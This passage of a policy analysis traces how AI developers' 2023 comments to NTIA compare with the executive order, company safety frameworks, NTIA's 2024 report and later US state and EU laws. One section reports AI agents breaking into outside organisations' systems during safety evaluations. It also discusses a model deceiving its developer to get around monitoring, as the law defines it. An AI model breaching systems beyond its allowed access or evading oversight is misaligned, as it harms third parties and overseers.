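| Register large training runs | Anthropic: require it before training. OpenAI: "could be appropriate to consider" | None | Report current and planned training |
| External red teaming | Anthropic: a condition of release once good testers exist | Promised for new frontier models | Report results; no duty to use outsiders |
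| Disclose evaluations | Anthropic: require it, confidentially where necessary | Public reports promised | Red-team results go to the government |
| Hold a licence | OpenAI and Microsoft: for future, highly capable models | None | None |
| Halt above a risk threshold | Anthropic: once research establishes one | None | None |

Of Anthropic's proposals, registration came closest to becoming law in the form the company wanted. Its proposed registry and the executive order's reporting requirement both covered planned training and used the same cutoff. The order also required information about model weights and computing clusters.

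In the voluntary commitments, companies promised external red teaming, but the promise was not legally binding. The executive order legally required reporting but did not address testing by outsiders. Anthropic had wanted a single binding rule that made external red teaming a condition of release.

Neither the voluntary commitments nor the executive order included licensing, although two of the four companies had supported it and Microsoft repeated its support just before the July announcement. The simplest explanation is that a President can use an existing statute to collect information, but a general licence to build AI models would almost certainly have needed a new law from Congress.

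The executive order included a modified version of Microsoft's know-your-customer idea for datacentres. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. He relied on a different statute for this, one on economic emergencies, which did not cover American customers.

The order is also consistent with Google's preference for existing regulators. NIST would write guidance, and the Department of Homeland Security would incorporate NIST's risk framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure. Other agencies would then move to make parts of those guidelines compulsory. But the order only "encouraged" independent regulators to take part, including the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which would have been among the more important regulators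 in Google's plan.

### Anthropic's threshold, by law and by its own policy

On 19 September, three months after asking NTIA for a risk threshold backed by law, Anthropic published a version for itself, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy is a safety framework (a developer's own policy that ties capability tests to safeguards or a halt). It sorts models into AI Safety Levels, and Anthropic placed its then-current models at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early autonomous abilities. Anthropic promised to test its models during training, at least after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and to pause if a model was about to need safeguards that were not ready. It also promised not to deploy a level 3 model if expert red teamers found a meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. This last promise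 is a duty to pass a test, the third rule in the Heron example. Neither the White House commitments nor the executive order included such a duty.

The policy kept the main mechanism of the June proposal, in which a test result triggers a halt until the safeguards are good enough. It was stricter in that the halt could apply to training as well as deployment. It also took effect immediately, whereas the June proposal depended on research with no deadline and then on Congress.

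The policy left enforcement to Anthropic instead of a regulator. If a new version of Claude had performed well enough on a test for help with biological weapons to raise concern, the June proposal would have required Anthropic to tell a regulator, who would have reviewed the case while the model stayed off the market. Under the policy, Anthropic decided whether the model had crossed the risk threshold and whether its safeguards were sufficient. It reported the results to its own board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in choosing directors. The board could amend the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic later revised it. The executive order would have given officials some of the notice required by the June proposal, but only for a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it gave them no power to keep the model off the market.

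Self-enforcement has some advantages. Anthropic knew its models better than any agency did in 2023, and it could replace a bad test in a week, while a regulator might need a year. But Anthropic would also lose money from a halt, and words such as "substantially" made it easy for the company to conclude that no halt was needed.

Competition is the more serious problem. If Anthropic pauses for six months and Larkfield does not, Anthropic loses customers and the world still gets a dangerous model. A legal threshold would stop both companies, so each could be more honest about its results without losing customers to the other. Anthropic's policy could show that such a rule was workable, and perhaps shame other companies into copying it, but it could not bind them.

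### OpenAI's and Microsoft's versions

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December. It rates models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower after safeguards, and would keep developing one only if it scored high or lower.

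Most of this corresponds to the conditions that OpenAI had told NTIA a licence could include, but there was no longer a licence. OpenAI's leadership would make the decisions, and its board could reverse them. The framework was firmer about outside assessment than the June comment, since it provided for qualified third parties to audit the scores. But OpenAI would decide how often audits took place, so a rushed release might not get one.

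Microsoft's October statement describes an older arrangement. Microsoft and OpenAI had defined capability thresholds together. Before releasing a model that reached one, they submitted it to a joint Deployment Safety Board for review, as they did with GPT-4. Teams from both companies documented the risks they had found and what they had done about them, using outside evaluations "as appropriate". Microsoft then reviewed its own products separately, with their filters and other safeguards in place. Reaching a threshold triggered a review, a weaker response than Anthropic's halt, and both companies on the board stood to profit from a release. Microsoft still called for licences in the same statement, so it did not present the board as a substitute for them.

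### Did the comments cause any of this?

Showing that Anthropic wrote part of the executive order would take evidence about how officials drafted it, not just these resemblances. Strong evidence would include a dated draft in which 10^26 appeared only after someone had circulated Anthropic's letter, a citation of the letter in a White House memo, or an account by an official who took part in the drafting.

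The published documents offer much less. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), the opening of its report on the inquiry, notes that the July commitments include measures that "relate to queries in the RFC". This connects the commitments to the subject of NTIA's questions but not to any company's answers. NTIA also reports that one of its employees read every comment, but NTIA did not write the order. The order's provisions on testing and reporting cite statutes and earlier orders but no comments. The lack of such citations is only weak evidence against influence, since executive orders seldom cite letters from companies.

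The companies also had more direct ways to reach the White House. According to the official fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May, before any of the four had replied to NTIA. The White House then hosted a second meeting, on cybersecurity, at the companies' request. By 21 July the administration was preparing an executive order. If Anthropic's ideas did reach the drafters, they may well have done so through conversation rather than through its written comments.

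Other organisations made similar proposals. In July 2023, CNAS (2023), a national-security think tank, recommended that the government track the datacentres able to produce frontier models and that laboratories assess risks before training and deployment. GovAI, a research centre, told NTIA that policymakers needed more information about foundation models and that audits and assessments could provide it.

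The shared figure of 10^26 is the most striking match, but it is only weak evidence that officials took the number from Anthropic's letter. Officials who wanted to spare existing models and catch the next generation needed a number somewhat above GPT-4's estimated training compute, and 10^26 is the next power of ten. If they had an even chance of choosing it without seeing the letter, the match doubles the odds that they took it from Anthropic. The much lower cutoff for biological models, which Anthropic had not suggested, shows that the drafters had at least one other source or did some of the work themselves.

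Influence is easier to trace in the companies' own frameworks. Anthropic wrote both the June proposal and the September policy, so their similarity can be explained by the company repeating its own ideas. But writing to NTIA did not necessarily lead Anthropic to adopt the policy, since it had been testing models for dangerous abilities with ARC since 2022. The comments cannot be the origin of Microsoft's review board, because Microsoft dates its process to 2021, two years before the inquiry.

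## How NTIA's March 2024 report used the comments

NTIA published its report on the inquiry on 27 March 2024, nine and a half months after the comment deadline. It cited the comments in its footnotes, so readers can check how it used each company's proposals, whereas the White House left little evidence of what it had taken from them. NTIA's recommendations went further than what OpenAI proposed in its comment, but not as far as what Microsoft proposed. NTIA recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluation of high-risk AI, but it did not include licences in its eight recommendations.

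### Who commented

NTIA received more than 1,440 comments and attributed about 1,250 to individuals and about 175 to organisations or people writing on their behalf. Companies and trade associations wrote about 48% of the 175, nonprofit advocacy groups 37%, and academic and other research organisations 15%. The AI company Imbue sorted the same comments for its *Where are the good policy ideas?* and counted 83 from companies and industry groups, 76 from nonprofits and 27 from academic groups, an industry share of 45%. Part of the difference probably comes from staff who submitted an organisation's comment under their own names.

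These comments are good evidence of what an organisation was willing to say in public in June 2023, but not of public opinion, because the commenters selected themselves. Comment totals are also a poor measure of support, because a trade association that speaks for hundreds of firms counts the same as one person who writes two sentences.

The comments also don't show what a company would accept in a bill. Endorsing "independent audits" in a comment commits a company to nothing, and it can later oppose a clause that lets the auditor publish without the company's approval. OpenAI's written comment took a weaker position on audits than Altman had taken in his Senate testimony less than four weeks earlier.

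Imbue found that companies and industry groups generally favoured self-regulation, while nonprofits and academics wanted enforceable legal standards. Of the twenty companies that used the exact phrase "risk-based" to describe regulation, only Imbue opposed that approach. Every group that mentioned NIST's voluntary risk framework, or one like it, did so favourably.

### What individuals worried about

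Individuals wrote nearly seven of every eight comments. To summarise these, Imbue had GPT-4 answer 15 yes-or-no questions about each of 1,198 comments, such as whether the writer called for regulation of AI. Imbue asked each question at least three times and kept the most common answer, according to its *Methodology for analyzing the individual comments to the NTIA’s AI RFC*. Imbue excluded 64 comments, mostly because they were duplicates, too short or too long.

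Imbue then compared GPT-4 with human readers. Its staff settled on reference answers for 18 comments, and 406 paid readers answered the same questions about 929 comments, including those 18. GPT-4 matched the reference answers slightly more often than the paid readers did, though the difference may be due to chance.

According to Imbue's *The need for trust*, three quarters of the commenters called for regulation. Their most common worries were copyright and their own incomes. Deepfakes, misinformation and discrimination came up much less often. Only 9% described a harm they had suffered themselves, while two thirds described harm to a group.

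Artists were overrepresented, making up 21% of these commenters but 1.6% of the American workforce. Even if every artist called for regulation, about 68% of the other commenters must have done so too, so artists cannot account for all of the demand. But the other commenters had also chosen to write in, and Imbue warned that its results could not show how the American public felt. The question also did not distinguish between kinds of regulation. A novelist who wanted payment for her books counted the same as someone who wanted licences for frontier models, so the figure of three quarters does not show support for any specific proposal from the developers.

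The results are least reliable on fears that AI would behave out of control or lack human values, which are the fears closest to the developers' own subject. Paid readers agreed least about whether a commenter had expressed these fears. Both they and GPT-4 tended to find worries that the commenter had not expressed.

*When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) raises a broader problem with this kind of analysis. Agencies now use language models to sort public comments, and usually check a model's accuracy on a small validated sample. That check cannot show whether another model would have organised the same comments quite differently. Imbue's 18 reference comments are a very small sample, although its results are more credible because paid readers worked on most of the collection. Imbue was also a party to the inquiry, and argued in *Our submission to the NTIA's AI accountability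 RFC* that governments should not defer to industry on AI policy.

Goodman, the report's principal author, found that about 47% of individual commenters were alarmed that companies were training AI on copyrighted works without consent, payment or credit. Yet NTIA wrote almost nothing about intellectual property in the report, because the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office were already studying it. This division of labour was sensible, but it meant that individuals' most common complaint had little effect on the recommendations. The developers had an advantage because they wrote about testing and disclosure, which NTIA had asked about.

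### What the developers had not offered

Civil-society groups and academics wanted duties that would give people outside the industry some power over it. The research institute Data & Society asked for compulsory public documentation, impact assessments and ways for people to get redress. Its *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration’s Request for Comment* (2023) distinguished an audit, which checks whether a system works as claimed or meets a standard, from an impact assessment, which examines what the system does to people and communities. An auditor might confirm that a system used by Harrow, the invented bank, predicts unpaid loans as accurately as the bank says. An impact assessor would also ask what happens to a neighbourhood where Harrow refuses nearly everyone. The four developers had concentrated on the kind of question an auditor would ask.

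Data & Society wanted a federal agency to make developers consult the people a system might affect, correct harms where they could, and publish parts of their documentation. People could then challenge a careless assessment in court. Otherwise, it argued, trade secrecy and excessive trust in machines make it hard for a victim to prove anything. The Cordell Institute, a law and medicine centre at Washington University in St. Louis, similarly told NTIA that audits and certificates would not create real accountability without strong, enforceable consumer and civil rights law.

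The research and advocacy group EPIC, in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023), called for mandatory measures whatever the data or setting, with no lighter duties for less sensitive uses. When NTIA asked how government could encourage good documentation, EPIC answered, "Require it." It also wanted regular independent testing, starting before deployment. Systems that make or inform decisions about individuals would have yearly audits for accuracy, bias and disparate impact (a worse effect on one group, whether or not anyone intended it).

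EPIC's uniform rule would prevent companies from avoiding duties by calling their own systems low-risk, but it would also make a florist pay to test a program that predicts her rose sales. EPIC partly anticipated this objection and wanted the government to lend smaller organisations training and auditing staff. Exempting businesses like hers would still be reasonable if a regulator decided who qualified.

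EPIC also warned that a quality certificate could lead consumers to think a system was free of risk. AI systems change often, so EPIC did not want anyone to treat a passed test as "a clean bill of health".

Several groups worried about who would hire the auditors. According to Goodman, the Center for Democracy and Technology feared that companies would avoid independent and rigorous auditors. Data & Society suggested paying for audits from other sources or pooled funds. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wanted rules to stop auditors from taking industry jobs for several years. Such a ban would make auditors more independent, but it could also discourage skilled people from becoming auditors. It also conflicts with Anthropic's proposal for staff exchanges between auditors and labs.

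Researchers wanted access to AI systems without having to depend on a company's goodwill. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group told NTIA that the government should mandate access to the technical infrastructure of important AI systems. ARC pointed to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which places a team inside every major bank in the city. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models also recommended mandated access for red teaming, but Goodman describes that access as subject to the provider's consent, which would weaken the mandate considerably.

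Goodman lists the US Chamber of Commerce among the commenters who thought voluntary commitments to audits or other independent evaluations would be enough. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wanted policymakers to encourage self-assessment by companies' internal teams. Johnson & Johnson preferred rules that reward companies for finding and fixing faults over rules that fine them for finding any. A company that expects a fine for every fault it finds does have a reason to stop looking, but a legislature could deal with this by making tests compulsory and treating promptly reported faults leniently.

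### NTIA's reasoning and recommendations

NTIA described accountability as a chain in which information about a system makes independent evaluation possible, and evaluation gives regulators, courts and customers grounds to impose consequences. It therefore wrote that disclosure alone does not make a company accountable. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, opens its records to an outside laboratory, which finds that Larkfield's model Heron can write working cyberattacks. If nobody can act on the finding, Larkfield can publish it and continue as before.

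The agency made eight recommendations. The first three concern guidance, the next two support, and the last three regulatory requirements:

1. Develop guidelines for AI audits and auditors.
2. Improve standard disclosures, such as model cards and plain-language labels.
3. Recommend how existing liability rules should apply to AI, and what to add to them.
4. Invest in test data, computing power, skilled staff and support for red teamers.
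5. Fund research on evaluation, access tools and ways to trace AI-generated content.
6. Require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk models and systems "as needed".
7. Build government capacity to handle AI risks that cut across sectors.
8. Require government suppliers, contractors and grantees to adopt sound AI governance practices.

The sixth recommendation matters most for the developers. It depends on an agency having the legal authority to require an evaluation and on someone designating the model or system as high-risk. The government controls both conditions. Anthropic's proposed red-teaming mandate, by contrast, would have taken effect only once there were enough good outside testers.

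NTIA also wanted some evaluations to go ahead before standards were agreed. It wrote that if standards came late, evaluators would have to earn trust through their criteria and methods. At a minimum, it wanted audits to check a company's own claims. If Larkfield says that Heron refuses 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks, an auditor can send Heron 1,000 such requests. If Heron helps with 80 of them, the claim is false, and Larkfield may already face a penalty under consumer protection law. Larkfield could avoid this check by claiming little, but NTIA also supported evaluations against criteria that the company had not chosen.

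It is less clear whether Heron would count as high-risk before anyone had built a product on it. NTIA wanted agencies to judge risk by deployment and use, and admitted that this was difficult without a specific use in mind. But its recommendation included "model classes", and Goodman wrote that some models should not be deployed before an independent evaluation. An agency could use this to justify testing Heron early, though the recommendation sets no threshold, such as Anthropic's 10^26 FLOP, for deciding which models to test.

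### From a licence to a certificate

In outlining the report, NTIA mentioned "pre-release certification (or licensing) in some cases". The recommendation itself omits licensing and refers to compulsory independent evaluation "and/or certification", which for some models should happen both before and after release.

A compulsory certificate could still work much like a licence, since Larkfield could not release Heron without one. The main difference is that a private body might issue it. If Larkfield chose and paid that body, this would create the conflict of interest the Center for Democracy and Technology described.

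The words "and/or" matter even more, because they left agencies to choose between making Larkfield run a test and making Heron pass one.

### What NTIA took from each developer

Goodman cites all four companies, sometimes for proposals that NTIA then changed. The last column compares each proposal with NTIA's own conclusions.

| Developer | Proposal or claim cited | NTIA's response |
|---|---|---|
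| Anthropic | Compulsory red teaming before release | Narrowed to required evaluation of high-risk models and systems, as needed |
| Anthropic | Most red-teaming talent works in private labs | Accepted; recommended federal support |
| OpenAI | Voluntary commitments on testing | Accepted as useful, but legal requirements may also be necessary |
| OpenAI | System cards that describe more than the model | Accepted, with a call for standard formats |
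| Microsoft | Licences for foundation models and datacentres | Narrowed to evaluation or certification in some cases |
| Microsoft | Federal suppliers declare that they follow NIST's framework | Broadened to contractors and grantees, who must adopt sound practices |
| Microsoft | Public registry of high-risk systems | Accepted as a possible task, with registries of incidents and audits added |
| Google | Existing regulators enforce, with NIST guiding them | Accepted in part; wanted a stronger centre |
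| Google | Openness can conflict with accuracy and security | Accepted; noted interest in government guidance on the conflicts |

In a footnote, Goodman summarises Anthropic's main proposal as mandatory adversarial testing before release, through NIST or researcher access. The footnote omits Anthropic's condition that good outside testers must exist first, although Goodman uses the reason for that condition elsewhere as evidence of a shortage of evaluators. NTIA therefore accepted both the case for mandatory testing and the obstacle to it, but did not make testing wait until there were enough evaluators. It called the order of the work an urgent question for policymakers and left Anthropic's timing problem unsolved.

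One footnote in NTIA's report groups OpenAI with the Chamber of Commerce as a supporter of voluntary commitments, while another cites it for considering compulsory risk assessments and safeguards. Both are fair readings, because OpenAI's comment supported voluntary commitments for the present and licences for future models. But anyone who read only the first footnote would think OpenAI's comment was more hostile to regulation than it was.

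NTIA's discussion of system cards is more critical. Goodman quotes OpenAI's argument for describing the whole system, then compares what developers had published. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 had declined to disclose the model's size, hardware, training compute or dataset construction. Meta had listed the percentage of LLaMA's training data that came from each source, but a few months later it described LLaMA 2's training data only as a new mix of publicly available data.

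Such differences make it hard to tell whether a developer is withholding information or does not have it. NTIA wanted some of these documents to become standard industry practice. It thought legislation could speed this up but was not necessary. Standard practice alone would do little to fix OpenAI's omissions, which were deliberate.

Goodman also quotes Microsoft's blueprint, which had called transparency reports a helpful way to chart progress if the whole industry adopted them. She then notes that the European Union already requires such reports from large online platforms, and that disclosure at a company's discretion is less useful than standard, regular disclosure. She cites the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, who had called platforms' reports "transparency theater". For example, if Larkfield can choose what to report, it can publish Heron's cyberattack scores only in years when they are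 good.

In a footnote, NTIA cited Google's proposal for NIST and the existing regulators, Microsoft's for a new regulator, and the academics' for a "meta-agency" as evidence of interest in federal capacity across sectors, although these were rival plans. NTIA agreed with Google and Data & Society that sector regulators should handle AI in their own fields. But it also wanted a central body, new or existing, that could help set baseline requirements and oversee evaluation and certification, whereas Google's proposed hub would only have given advice.

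### Recommendations without force

The report imposed no obligations on companies, so it did not require OpenAI to disclose more about GPT-4 or Anthropic to give outside testers access. NTIA also could not order other agencies to follow its recommendations, which had no deadlines.

Some of the recommendations needed less new law than others. The eighth was easier to carry out because the government can set conditions when it buys software, though a developer could avoid them by not selling to the government. A financial regulator with suitable powers could require an evaluation of Harrow's lending system. But no agency had clear authority to require an evaluation of Heron itself before release, so the most important recommendation for frontier developers depended largely on Congress.

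## Which proposed duties became law by the end of 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, ending the duty to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations. Congress had passed nothing to replace it by 2 December 2026, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described states as moving ahead without comprehensive federal legislation. The binding rules came from California, New York, Illinois and the European Union.

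| Duty | Law | Who must comply | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation |
| Much the same, plus registration of the company | New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Nearly the same developers | $1 million, then $3 million |
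| Evaluate and red-team models | EU AI Act, since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" in the EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Illinois's SB 315, from 1 January 2028 | Nearly the same developers as in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Have a model assessed by an approved outside body | California's SB 813 and AB 1405, signed in September 2026 | Nobody, because the scheme is voluntary | None |
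| Hold a licence to train or release a model | No general US law | Nobody | None |

None of these laws makes outside red teaming a condition of release, which was the main thing Anthropic asked NTIA for in 2023.

### Disclosure and registration

California's *Senate Bill No. 53*, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires developers to publish much of what OpenAI and Anthropic had been publishing by choice. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Anthropic's comment and Biden's order. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a model that takes 9 × 10^25 operations to train and another 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune is covered.

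Every developer above the line must publish a short report with each new model, giving facts such as its intended uses and the languages it supports. The heavier duties fall only on a "large" developer, one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. It must:

- publish a safety framework and follow it, explaining how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does then, and how it guards unreleased weights
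- summarise, with each release, its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company

The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain serious crimes without supervision, or evades control.

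Larkfield, the invented developer, needs 1.7 × 10^26 operations to train Heron, so SB 53 covers it. But if Larkfield had only $200 million in revenue last year, it can publish the short report and leave out everything it knows about Heron's skill at cyberattacks. Anthropic's proposed registry had no revenue test. SB 53's test spares start-ups some expense, but a laboratory with rich investors and few customers can train a model as dangerous as anyone else's. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and that more legislation may be needed then.

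SB 53's most useful provision makes a company's own safety framework enforceable. In 2023, nobody outside Anthropic could make it follow its Responsible Scaling Policy. Now California's Attorney General can sue a large developer that breaks its published framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. The law also protects safety employees who report violations that the Attorney General might otherwise never discover.

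The company still writes the framework, though, and can change it as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If Larkfield promises to halt at a certain level of danger and finds in March that Heron is about to reach that level, Larkfield could raise the level and explain why. The change would at least be public, but embarrassment may be the only consequence. The maximum fine of $1 million is also small, at 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just counts as large.

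New York and Illinois followed the same pattern. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois act closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of SB 53 and of New York's amended RAISE Act. One difference is the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident. California allows developers 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois allows 72 hours, or 24 hours in urgent cases, according to the Illinois Senate GOP (2026).

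Registration became law in a much more limited form. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) lists registering with state regulators among the Illinois duties. Developers file disclosure statements with the state's emergency management agency, which may publish a list of those that comply. Officials learn from these filings which companies exist, but not when a developer will start training a model or how many chips it will use, which is what Anthropic wanted a government to know. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report this either.

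The EU's AI Act comes closer. It requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the law's computing threshold, which the developer can usually work out before training. SB 53 may yet move in this direction. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to update the law's definitions, and it must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them. They could not tell if the threshold depended only on what a model can do.

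### Testing, and what a test can now do

The state laws require developers to describe their tests but don't prescribe any, a weakness they share with Biden's order. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to explain how the company uses third parties to assess risk, and on a plain reading, a company that seldom uses them can say so. The summaries that developers send the state cover "any assessment" of internal use, so a company that assesses less has less to report.

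The EU AI Act goes further by requiring providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document adversarial testing (Article 55). The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The requirements also apply to American companies that offer such models in Europe. The maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in turnover is €600 million.

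The EU AI Act requires developers to test their models, but it sets no passing score and does not itself require outside testers. The Commission can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it for refusing. This power resembles the halt Anthropic proposed in 2023, except that Anthropic's version would have stopped deployment as soon as a model failed.

All of these laws, like the comments to NTIA, mostly treat testing as the safe stage before the dangerous one. That view was reasonable in 2023, but it stopped being reasonable in July 2026, when a safety test itself caused harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while they were being evaluated. Anadolu Agency reported later that month that Anthropic's models had also breached three organisations, during evaluations that the company had set up wrongly.

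A developer might not have to report such a break-in under SB 53. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. An agent that steals passwords from a stranger's server without hurting anyone could fall outside every category. The duty to publish a report with each release wouldn't require disclosure of the break-in, because the statute doesn't count giving a model to others mainly for evaluation as deployment.

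So a testing rule now has to cover the laboratory as well as the model. It should specify how developers isolate a test from the internet, who monitors it and can stop it, and how soon developers must warn anyone whose systems the model has entered. It should also bind outside evaluators, because an auditor with a fine-tuned model and a poorly isolated network could cause the same accident. Some federal proposals have started to address this. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell that would require developers to report loss of control over autonomous agents and failures of critical safeguards.

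### Audits with a starting date

In 2025, California's legislature dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing the bill. An earlier draft would have made large developers hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they followed their own safety protocols. The duty would have started in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to *SB 53*, an analysis of that draft by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

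Illinois adopted a yearly audit requirement when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the audit as a significant step beyond the laws in California and New York. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, two years earlier than in the Californian draft.

Under the Illinois bill as it went to the governor, the auditor reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the law, explains material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls, as summarised in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The report must also give the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest. State officials can read it in full, while the public gets a high-level summary.

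Suppose Larkfield's framework says its own staff will spend five days testing whether its model, Heron, can write cyberattacks. The auditor finds records of five days' work by qualified people and signs the report. She does not have to test Heron herself or say that five days was far too short, but she would probably notice if Larkfield had spent two days and claimed five. NTIA had wanted audits to check at least a company's own claims. Illinois now requires roughly that minimum, whereas the red-teaming mandate Anthropic proposed would have required people to attack the model.

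The independence rules are better than anything the four companies proposed in 2023. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the auditor must have suitable experience and access to all necessary materials, and Illinois also bars financial conflicts of interest. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so the conflict of interest that worried commenters in 2023 remains.

Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but hardly any exist for AI. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups, opposing a different bill, called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". Trade groups have an interest in making that argument, but Anthropic made much the same one in 2023, when it wanted the mandate it proposed to wait until good testers existed.

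Illinois addressed the problem by setting a start date for audits. Prospective auditors have almost 18 months from the signing to hire staff and agree on methods, and they know they will have paying customers after that. If they aren't ready, the first audits may be poor, and a poor audit can make a careless company look respectable. That still seems better than Anthropic's open-ended condition, which didn't require anyone to prepare.

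California chose a voluntary scheme. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the law, which takes effect on 1 January, a "voluntary flexible framework". The approved assessors, known as independent verification organisations, must remain independent of the companies they assess. CIO Dive also reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. Anthropic and Microsoft had wanted registries of training runs and high-risk systems instead.

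Participation is optional, so a good company might use the scheme to show customers that its claims are true, but the scheme doesn't bind bad companies that stay out. It may be more valuable indirectly, because any credible auditors and usable standards that California produces in 2027 could help Illinois, which will need both a year later.

### Did the United States ever require a licence?

No US law requires every frontier developer to obtain permission before training or releasing a model, an idea OpenAI and Microsoft put forward in 2023. The executive order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 imposes no mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permits for new models (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Trump had postponed a broader version in May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and others in the industry.

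Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department still imposed a licence requirement on one company. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without an export licence. The ban applied inside the United States too, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the company had to shut off both models entirely. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised other developers to consider whether they needed such checks.

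The department imposed the controls under existing law. HEAL Security, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the department used a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule that lets officials require a licence where they see an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use. The department withdrew the controls about three weeks later, after a review with Anthropic. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that "a license is no longer required" to export the models.

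Legally, this licence was required only for sharing a model with foreigners, so Anthropic could have gone on serving Americans without one. In practice, the requirement took both models off the market. It also lacked nearly everything that made Microsoft's licensing plan defensible: a known threshold, checks during training, and a regulator that worked with the developer throughout. The demand came after release, and Anthropic had no published standard from which to learn in advance what its models had to satisfy.

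Anthropic complied but disputed the reason. It described the government's finding as a narrow potential jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards, and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that argument, but it still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Opponents of licences in 2023 had feared official discretion, and this episode gave them a good example of it. It also gave supporters an argument, because the government had no proper licensing law and improvised a substitute.

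According to DW, the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The request was not a licensing requirement, but OpenAI had reason to comply because it had just seen the government take stronger action against a competitor.

### Bills in Congress, and the threat to the state laws

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments from developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". Developers would not need a licence, so Larkfield could release Heron without asking and would have to stop only if the Secretary ordered it to. If such a law had been in force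 in June, the government would at least have had to make a finding about catastrophic risk, instead of treating a safeguard problem as an export.

An earlier discussion draft by the same two members, the Great American AI Act, did include licences, but for organisations that audit developers. A federal centre would have issued the licences, and large developers would have had to hire a licensed auditor for checks twice a year. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward a far stronger proposal, which would bar the release of "superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until Congress set up a safety agency. Neither proposal had become law by December.

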